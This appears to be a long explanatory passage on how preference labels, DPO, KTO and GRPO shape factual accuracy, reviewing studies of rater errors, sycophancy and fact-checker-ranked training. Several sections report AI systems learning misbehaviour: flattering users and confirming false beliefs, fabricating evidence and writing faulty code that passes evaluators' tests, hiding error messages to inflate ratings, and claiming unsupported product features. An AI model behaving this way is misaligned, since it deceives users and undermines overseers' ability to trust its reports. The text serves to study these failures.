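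Both figures compare the ordinal loss with plain Bradley–Terry. Compared with the three hand-tuned methods, the best ordinal version had the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. The same loss would work in DPO, with implicit rewards in place of explicit ones, but Afsharrad and colleagues leave testing that to future work.

ResponseRank, from Kaufmann and colleagues, ranks comparisons by strength of preference and doesn't need cut-offs. It trains the reward model to produce larger reward gaps for comparisons ranked higher. On real preference data, measuring strength by agreement among four annotators raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry. Asking annotators whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response times had worked in simulations but did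 poorly on the real data, perhaps because the annotators were also filling in other fields.

Both papers measure how well reward models predict general preferences. Neither reports training a policy to be factually accurate, so their results don't show that a model would state fewer falsehoods if its training accounted for the gap between 10 and 0 true claims.

### Why a true answer can become less likely

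The pairwise loss can also fall while the true answer becomes less likely, whatever the margin. The loss depends on the difference between two log probabilities, which can grow while both fall. Suppose β is 1, a true answer starts at 20% and a false one at 10%, and training moves them to 10% and 1%. The true answer was twice as likely as the false one and is now ten times as likely, so the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. But the model now gives the true answer half as often, and the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 70% to 89%.

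Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It happens because the same parameters determine the probabilities of both answers. A change that lowers the loser's probability also lowers the probabilities of answers that the model represents in a similar way, often including the winner. They find that the winner's probability tends to fall more when the model's internal representations of the two answers are more similar.

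One experiment showed that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response even in a very simple setting. A model read a statement and replied with one token to show whether it agreed, and DPO trained it on a single prompt to prefer one token to another. In every setting tested, the preferred token's probability dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in training. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this did little harm because most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". When a smaller model, OLMo-1B, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and that of the opposite answer, "Yes", rose sharply.

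The effect also appears in ordinary training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of both winners and losers fell sharply after DPO, including on test prompts. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the winner's probability.

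None of these experiments used factual questions, but pairs made for factual training seem likely to have the same problem. "She won it in 1911" and "She won it in 1912" differ by one digit, and two biographies with 9 and 8 true claims may share nearly all their text.

When both answers in a ranked pair are false, the label doesn't show that they are wrong. If a labeler ranks "1935" above "1936" for the year of Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, the loss has no term for the correct year, 1911, and training can lower the loss by making 1935 more likely. Such a pair may still be informative if one answer is closer to the truth. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by training on wrong answers only.

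### KTO and marks on single answers

KTO doesn't need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each answer has one mark, desirable or undesirable. The method first computes how much more likely the policy makes the answer than the reference model does, and then compares this with a reference point $z_0$:

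$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Training raises the average of $v$. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are normally both 1, but a developer can change them when one mark is much more common than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15 and leaving $\lambda_U$ at 1 when there are ten undesirable answers for every desirable one.

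The reference point $z_0$ discourages the policy from making a desirable answer more likely by shifting its behavior everywhere, because that shift also raises $z_0$ and barely improves $v$. To improve $v$, the policy has to raise the likelihood of desirable answers by more than its average shift. Computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so the method estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

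Two false answers would both be marked "undesirable", and KTO would make both less likely. For long answers, the marks depend on a threshold, like other binary labels made from grades. A cut-off of 9 true claims out of 10 puts the biography with 8 true claims in the same category as the fabrication. Turning rankings into marks can also lose differences between answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues marked every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, an assumption they call naive.

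KTO still did well when they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same preference data with both DPO and KTO. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, DPO scored 40.0% and KTO scored 53.5%. KTO scored 50.0% even when trained on only one answer from each pair. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that depends more on factual knowledge, DPO scored 58.2% and KTO scored 58.6%. The large gain was in mathematics, so these results are little evidence that KTO improves factual accuracy.

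KTO works with imperfect marks partly because examples with extreme values of $r_\theta - z_0$, where σ is flat, have almost no effect on training. If someone has marked a false answer desirable but the policy has already made it very unlikely, the mistake does little harm. For the same reason, a correct mark on an answer that is hard for the policy to learn can have little effect.

### GRPO and a group worked by hand

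GRPO works online. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and a verifier or reward model gives each one a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces the method to DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \delta}$$

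The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

If five biographies of the same person each make ten claims, of which 10, 9, 8, 8 and 0 respectively are true, a strict binary label gives a reward of 1 to the first and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is 0.2. The squared distances from the mean are 0.64 for the first biography and 0.04 for each of the others, which average 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. The advantage is a reward's difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation, so the first biography gets 0.8/0.4 = 2 and each of the others gets −0.2/0.4 = −0.5.

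If the reward is claim precision instead, the mean is 0.7. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49. Their average is 0.128, so the standard deviation is about 0.358.

| True claims out of 10 | Binary reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
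| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.0 | −1.96 |

The binary reward pushes the policy away from the biography with nine true claims exactly as strongly as from the fabrication. The graded reward pushes it strongly away from the fabrication and towards all the others, including the errors they contain.

GRPO also discards the overall level and spread of graded labels, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Five biographies with claim precision 0.53, 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.43 would get the same advantages as the graded column above. The best answer in a poor group therefore gets as large an advantage as a perfect answer in a good one. A binary reward avoids this when every answer fails, since all the rewards equal the mean and all the advantages are zero. The policy then learns nothing from that question, so it doesn't learn to prefer one false answer to another.

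According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is small for those questions. Some researchers leave the division out, which turns the binary advantages above into 0.8 and −0.2. But this puts less emphasis on questions the model rarely gets right, which may be the ones it most needs to learn from.

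The advantages then enter an objective that limits the size of each step. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which applies GRPO to the board game Go, writes it out in full. For one token of answer $i$, with $\rho$ as the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, the contribution is

$$\min\!\big(\rho A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

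The clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising the token's probability by more than 20% does not increase this term further. The objective averages the contributions over the tokens of each answer, then over the group.

Averaging over tokens can penalize each token of a long false answer less than each token of a short one. An advantage of −0.5 becomes −0.025 per token for a 20-token answer and −0.0025 for a 200-token one. *OR Else* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO, a revised version of GRPO, corrects a bias towards longer answers.

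### Ratings, preferences and yes/no marks on the same answers

It is hard to tell from most datasets whether ratings or rankings make better reward models, because the datasets contain different prompts and answers. Wang, Bukharin and their co-authors collected both kinds of label for the same answers. Annotators rated each of two answers on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then said which answer was better and by how much. At least three people judged most pairs. The researchers removed pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner, which left 7,118.

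The ratings and comparisons mostly agreed. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. But when two answers had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so the comparisons captured distinctions that the five-point scale missed.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The rating model learned to predict the helpfulness score $g$ by minimizing the squared error $(r(x,y) - g)^2$, which keeps both the level of a score and the distance between scores. The others learned from preferences. Their RewardBench scores were as follows, with "reasoning" covering correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and coding problems:

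| Training signal | Overall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 95.8 |
| Preferences, plain loss | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 | 94.8 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 | 96.7 |

Overall, ratings beat plain preferences by 1.5 points, and the scaled loss closed most of that gap. Combining the two signals worked best, and one further adjustment brought the combined model's score to 94.1. Plain preferences beat ratings by 2.1 points in the reasoning column, which is the closest to a test of correctness. These differences are small and come from one benchmark, and the reasoning column covers mathematics and code rather than facts about the world, so the results don't settle which format is better for factual accuracy. They are evidence against assuming that a finer label always produces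 a better judge of correctness.

The same lead author later worked on a binary format. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from written feedback on pairs of answers to 40,821 prompts. A language model extracted the principles behind each comment, such as "accuracy of information" or "code readability", and recorded whether the answer satisfied them. The researchers discarded the 13.8% that the model marked "partially", because the word could mean 10% or 90%. They also kept only principles on which the annotators' comments agreed. When three volunteers checked a sample, the majority agreed with the extracted labels 88.9% of the time.

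The reward model then receives a prompt, an answer and one principle, and predicts yes or no. Such models outperformed Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data. The best scores were 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, two tests that focus mainly on correctness. A developer can ask the model about accuracy separately from clarity or length, which an ordinary preference ranking mixes in unknown proportions. But the yes or no label comes from an annotator's comment, and nobody checked the answer's claims against a source, so if the annotator believed a false statement, the label for accuracy would be "yes".

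## Fluent but wrong answers that raters prefer

A rater who can't check a claim still has to label it, and can judge it only by how confident the answer sounds, how detailed and long it is, and how well it reads. A reward model trained to predict those labels learns the same cues, and training a language model with that reward model makes answers with those cues more likely, whether or not they are true.

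### From the rater's preference to the policy

Suppose a model is asked when Marie Curie received her second Nobel Prize. It gives one confident, false answer, "Marie Curie received her second Nobel Prize in 1912, for her work in chemistry," and one hedged, true answer, "I think it was 1911, but I'm not sure." In this example, raters without an encyclopedia prefer the false answer in 70 of 100 comparisons.

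Let $s$ be the false answer's implicit reward in DPO minus that of the true one. The comparisons that the false answer wins have a gradient weight of $\sigma(-s)$ and those it loses a weight of $\sigma(s)$, so the average push towards it is

$$0.7\,\sigma(-s) - 0.3\,\sigma(s) = 0.7 - \sigma(s)$$

At the start, $s$ is zero and the push is +0.2. The push stays positive until $s$ reaches 0.85, the gap that a Bradley–Terry reward model would also learn from these comparisons. The 30 correct labels slow the update but don't change its direction.

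If these are the only two answers, raters prefer the false one 70% of the time, and the reference model gives it 25% of the time, then the ideal policy gives it 44% of the time with β = 1, 64% with β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1.

With more than two answers, winning most comparisons isn't enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study prompts in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let $p$ be the reference model's probability of agreeing, and Δ the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. When β is large, so that training is gentle, the probability of agreeing changes by about

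$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

The sign of Δ determines whether training makes agreement more or less likely. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, Δ is positive exactly when the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one are positive. Suppose one agreeing answer faces ten equally likely corrections. It beats nine of them 60% of the time but loses 99% of the time to the tenth, which explains the mistake unusually well. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons. Its log-odds are 0.41 against each of the nine and −4.60 against the tenth, which average −0.09, so training makes agreement slightly less likely. Under stronger optimization, extreme rewards matter more, and a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse this effect.

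The factor $p(1-p)$ also matters. A model that almost never agrees with a particular false belief has little agreement for gentle training to amplify.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone changes what raters notice. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid the instruction from the raters. Crowdworkers then marked yes or no for whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a subset of about 300 answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error were:

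| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found that authoritative answers were about twice as likely as cautious ones to contain an error, but crowdworkers reported errors in authoritative answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones. Some of the difference the researchers found probably comes from length, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also knew their hypothesis when they checked the answers, though that seems unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 25%.

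Complex language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, but the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones.

Overall quality scores didn't reflect errors any better. In a separate experiment, people rated 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. A refusal lowered the score most, and a factual error much less. Raters also preferred longer answers, until the text began to repeat itself. Across the answers with varied tone, assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. That doesn't show which causes the other, but either way, a reward model trained on such scores could learn to reward assertiveness.

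### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by confirming a false belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for its source in preference data. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset, hh-rlhf, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used those features to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

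The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, was then tested on 266 common misconceptions. For 95% of them, it scored a well-written reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but the agreeing reply still scored higher on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Both corrections were true, and much of the difference between their scores came from the explanation.

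Sharma and colleagues used another reward model to pick each reply that agreed with a misconception from 4,096 candidates, so these falsehoods were unusually persuasive. They also showed pairs of replies to crowdworkers without internet access. The crowdworkers generally preferred a correction with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Optimizing for high scores from the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the language model became more likely to flatter users' work and repeat their mistakes, though it was already sycophantic before that stage. When Sharma and colleagues instead used best-of-N sampling, drawing several answers from an earlier model and keeping the one with the highest reward, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

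Shapira and colleagues' theory suggests that results are mixed because reward models can score agreement higher than correction on some prompts and lower on others. They tested this by adding a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N produced sycophantic answers more often as N grew, and on the others it produced them less often.

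The most recent study finds a weaker bias in the preference data than the simplest account would predict. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separate agreement with valid claims, which is often appropriate, from agreement with claims that call for correction. They measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable:

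| Dataset | All claims | Contested factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6% | +9.8% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +7.8% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +1.1% | −2.3% |

The gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, they were +14.5%, +14.2% and +4.1%. So raters don't simply like flattery. But a reward model might still learn from valid claims to reward agreement, and then reward agreement with false claims too.

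Voters in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes sycophancy worse, because people who hold a misconception will tend to reward answers that share it. The +23.4% in Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but it is weak evidence because the other datasets also differ in their annotators and instructions.

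Sycophancy can come from the prompt as well as from preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training.

Sycophancy has also appeared in a widely used product. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that after an April 2025 update, GPT-4o told a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful".

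### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

A policy might learn to exploit errors in the reward model without misleading people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program.

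Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One predicted people's judgments of such arguments, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

After training, 35 evaluators had three minutes and the passage to judge each argument, and 10 programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it. They didn't know which model had produced the answer, and earned more for correct judgments. Correctness barely improved in any setting, but approval rose. The last two columns show how often evaluators approved an answer when the models before and after training were both wrong:

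| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model fabricated more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, though it failed the evaluator's first test.

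Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and dispute that this was ordinary training. In a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they identify three main faults:

- The reward model never saw the passage, so it could judge how plausible an argument sounded but not whether the answer was right.
- The policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of passages that average around 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–89% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question.
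- In programming, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

Using the original code and the general reward model, Chandna and colleagues reproduced the finding that reward rose but accuracy did not improve. The trained policy picked the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model that could fit the full passage, showed the passage to both the policy and the reward model, and prompted the policy to reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

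They also tested the new model and prompts with the passages again shortened for the policy and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as reward rose, so the fall in the original experiment depended on more than the missing text.

In a reply printed with the critique, members of Wen's team said they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They added that popular training software often truncates text. They still considered the deception of the human evaluators unintended because they had never rewarded it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper didn't disclose these choices. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, so a reader could hardly have inferred the design from it.

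The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard training misleads people by default, at least for the question-answering task, because any policy would struggle to learn to answer correctly if neither it nor its judge could see the evidence. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, the programming experiment or the run with the task-specific reward model. The evaluators did approve more wrong answers, which shows that a policy trained against an uninformed judge can learn arguments that also fool people who have the passage and three minutes to read it. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

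### Deceptive inflation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, express this incentive mathematically. The team, which includes Scott Emmons, assumes that the model sees everything that happens and the rater sees only part of it. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a course of events $s$, and $G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)$ the value that the rater expects after seeing the visible part. The rater's overestimation error is

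$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big)$$

In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, a rater who sees the error gives the failed installation 0. If the assistant hides the error, the rater sees no sign of failure and thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. The rater's expected value is then 0.8 while the true value is 0, so the overestimation error is 0.8. Training on the rater's comparisons favors hiding the error.

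In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than the truly best policy by making raters overestimate its performance more on average. Lang and colleagues also define overjustification, in which the policy gives up some real value to correct a rater's low opinion, for example by filling the screen with logs to show that it did the work. They prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and training finds a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best, that policy must do at least one of these.

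For factual questions, the evidence is hidden from the rater. An invented quotation looks the same as a real one to a rater who doesn't look it up, so it can raise the expected value the rater assigns to a false answer. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who doesn't know how the policy tends to behave. A rater who knew exactly how often the policy invented quotations could discount them. A developer could also try to correct for what the rater can't see. This improved results in small experiments, but it requires knowing what the rater believes, and in some cases even that isn't enough to recover the true values.

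Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured this kind of behavior in a simulated shop. An assistant has a table of product features, while the customer can see only the prices. The customer asks for a feature, and the table shows that the cheapest product has it, lacks it, or has no entry for it. Liang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The figures are the shares of replies claiming that the product had the feature:

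| What the assistant's table showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the model had become confused about the facts, Liang and colleagues also put the question to it in multiple-choice form and used the probability $p$ it gave to "true" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index compares this belief with the explicit claim $y$, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

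$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. Take four statements to which a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it asserts only the first two, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts the first and third, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1, which means that its claims have nothing to do with its beliefs. Asserting only the last two gives a correlation of −1 and an index of 0 again, because systematic lying also depends on what the model believes.

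Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained model still largely encoded the truth but had become less likely to report it. The experiment is close to a worst case, because the reward was the customer's immediate satisfaction and the customer couldn't inspect the product. It shows how much training can change a small model's behavior under those conditions, but it doesn't measure how often commercial assistants mislead people.

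### The form of the label and the rater's knowledge

Most of these experiments used preferences or ratings, which might suggest that marking answers right or wrong would solve the problem. It wouldn't if the same raters did the marking. The two answers about Marie Curie might get these labels, with invented figures:

| Label | Rater who can't check | Rater with an encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | prefers the false answer 70% of the time | prefers the true answer 95% of the time |
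| Binary | marks the false answer correct 70% of the time, the true one 50% | marks only the true answer correct |
| Graded | gives the false answer 0.7 on average, the true one 0.5 | gives the false answer 0, the true one 1 |

All three labels from the first rater push the policy towards the false answer, and all three from the second push it towards the true one.

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers gave binary marks and still missed most of the errors in authoritative-sounding answers. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was also binary and involved no human rater, but it checked so little that faulty code could pass. They also trained policies on a binary reward for true correctness, which meant choosing the right answer for questions and passing every test for programs. Correctness improved, and the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose much less than before. The programming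 label was binary in both runs, and only the amount of checking behind it changed.

The form of the label still matters when two answers are equally true. Binary labels favor neither answer, but an informed rater who must rank them has to choose on some other ground, often style, so the policy learns about style from that pair. An informed rater shouldn't, however, rank a fluent false answer above a true one.

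Giving raters evidence helps only if they have the time and inclination to use it. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage. The programmers in that study spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. Automatic checks can reduce the time and effort required. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, for instance, the instructions to the reward model distinguished quotations that matched the passage word for word from those that didn't.

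Replacing people with a model judge doesn't remove the problem, because the judge's instructions can also favor style over accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for those most likely to make a model judge prefer sycophantic answers, and chose 20, including empathy and social harmony. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed one of these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasized the value. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the result shows that the wording of the instructions can affect sycophancy, but not that model judges generally encourage it.

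Instructions can also help. Sharma and colleagues added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Best-of-N sampling then selected less sycophantic answers than it did without the request, though on the misconceptions it still did much worse than with an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. A judge also needs evidence for facts it doesn't know. Even if it looks up every claim, the policy can still exploit how the judge counts claims.

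## Training on answer pairs ranked by factual accuracy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works the same way whether a preference comes from a crowdworker or a search of Wikipedia, so a developer can use a fact-checker to choose the more accurate answer in each pair.

### How FactTune makes and ranks its pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built a system of this kind, FactTune, that needs no human labels. It has four steps:

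1. **Sampling.** Llama-1-7B, a small model from Meta, writes ten short biographies of each of 288 people. For a second dataset, it writes six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions.
2. **Scoring.** An automatic version of FActScore, with GPT-3.5 extracting the claims, gives each answer its claim precision.
3. **Pairing.** Any two answers to the same prompt form a pair, and the one with the higher score wins. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 288 people yield up to 12,960, minus ties.
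4. **Training.** The policy first learns to imitate the sampled answers, then trains on the pairs with DPO.

Another version replaces Wikipedia with a model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. If 70% of the replies are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the claim's score is either the largest share, 0.7, or the expected confidence, 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The full answer's score is the average over its claims.

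Both formulas use only the resampled answers, so a biography gets the same score for this claim whether it gives 1955 or 1953. These labels therefore reward the policy for writing about things on which the model's answers agree, not directly for accuracy. A misconception repeated in all 20 answers would score 1.

The results for Llama-2-7B, with average numbers of true and false claims per answer, were:

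| Version of Llama-2-7B | Biographies, true / false | Accuracy | Medical, true / false | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Meta's Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
| Pairs ranked by Wikipedia | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
| Pairs ranked by confidence (largest share) | 11.7 / 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 70.6% |

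The published abstract reports error rates 53% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions, though earlier versions of the paper give other figures. The table supports the medical figure, but it shows the biography error rate falling from 22.6% to 12.0%, a 47% reduction. Since 12.0 is 53% of 22.6, the abstract may be giving the share of errors that remained.

Llama-2-Chat is also an easy baseline to beat, because nobody had trained it specifically to write these biographies. When Tian and colleagues applied FactTune to Llama-2-Chat, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 82.1% on biographies and from 61.9% to 66.7% on medical questions, cutting the error rate by about 21% and 13%. Training on one task and testing on the other helped less, with accuracies of 79.6% on biographies and 63.5% on medical questions. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues found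 that models tuned for factuality improved only slightly at best on unfamiliar datasets.

Because FactTune trains on the same kind of score that it reports, the policy could have learned to exploit the fact-checker. Tian and colleagues tested for this by hiring people to check 25 answers from each of two Llama-1-7B models. Human-rated accuracy rose from 58% with imitation alone to 85% with Wikipedia-ranked pairs for biographies, and from 66% to 84% for medical answers. These gains are large, although the sample is small. The writing became somewhat less fluent, with GPT-4 judging the Wikipedia-ranked model more fluent than the imitation-only model in 33 of 100 comparisons.

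The tuned model still makes errors. In the paper's sample output, it credits Greta Gerwig with a Best Actress nomination for *Lady Bird*, a film she directed but didn't appear in.

### Whose answers the pairs contain

Using the most accurate answers available as winners can make a model less accurate if the policy couldn't have written them. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested this approach with Llama-2-7B. The model's biographies had a FActScore of 39.1 when it wrote from memory and 55.4 when it could consult retrieved documents. Lin and colleagues then used DPO to train it to prefer the biographies written with documents to those written from memory. At test time, without documents, its FActScore fell to 23.5, and it made 34.9 false claims per biography, up from 22.0 before any fine-tuning.

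The preferred answers were more accurate on average, so wrong labels don't explain the result. Lin and colleagues suggest that the documents contained facts the model didn't know, and that training on them encouraged it to make unfamiliar claims. When they instead trained the model on ranked biographies it had written from memory, its FActScore rose to 41.6.

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, 49.2% of the sentences in its answers were correct. Training the model on its own answers raised the figure to 77.5%, but training it on another model's answers raised the figure only to 59.4%. When the winning answers came from the same Llama model with a reference document in its prompt, the figure fell to 39.4%.

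FLAME applies this lesson to a general assistant, which also has to write stories and give advice. A model first separates prompts that need factual answers, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the policy on human answers to the creative prompts and on its own earlier answers to the factual ones.

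For DPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and ranks them by how well they follow instructions. On factual prompts, a fact-checker also pairs the answers with the highest and lowest claim precision. Lin and colleagues discard this second pair if the answers' instruction-following scores differ by more than 0.5, which keeps the policy from learning to be accurate but unhelpful.

With Llama-2-70B, FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore for biographies than standard fine-tuning and DPO. A judge preferred FLAME's answers to general instructions over the standard model's 51.2% of the time, so there was no visible loss of helpfulness. However, Amatya and colleagues later reproduced only the gain in factuality.

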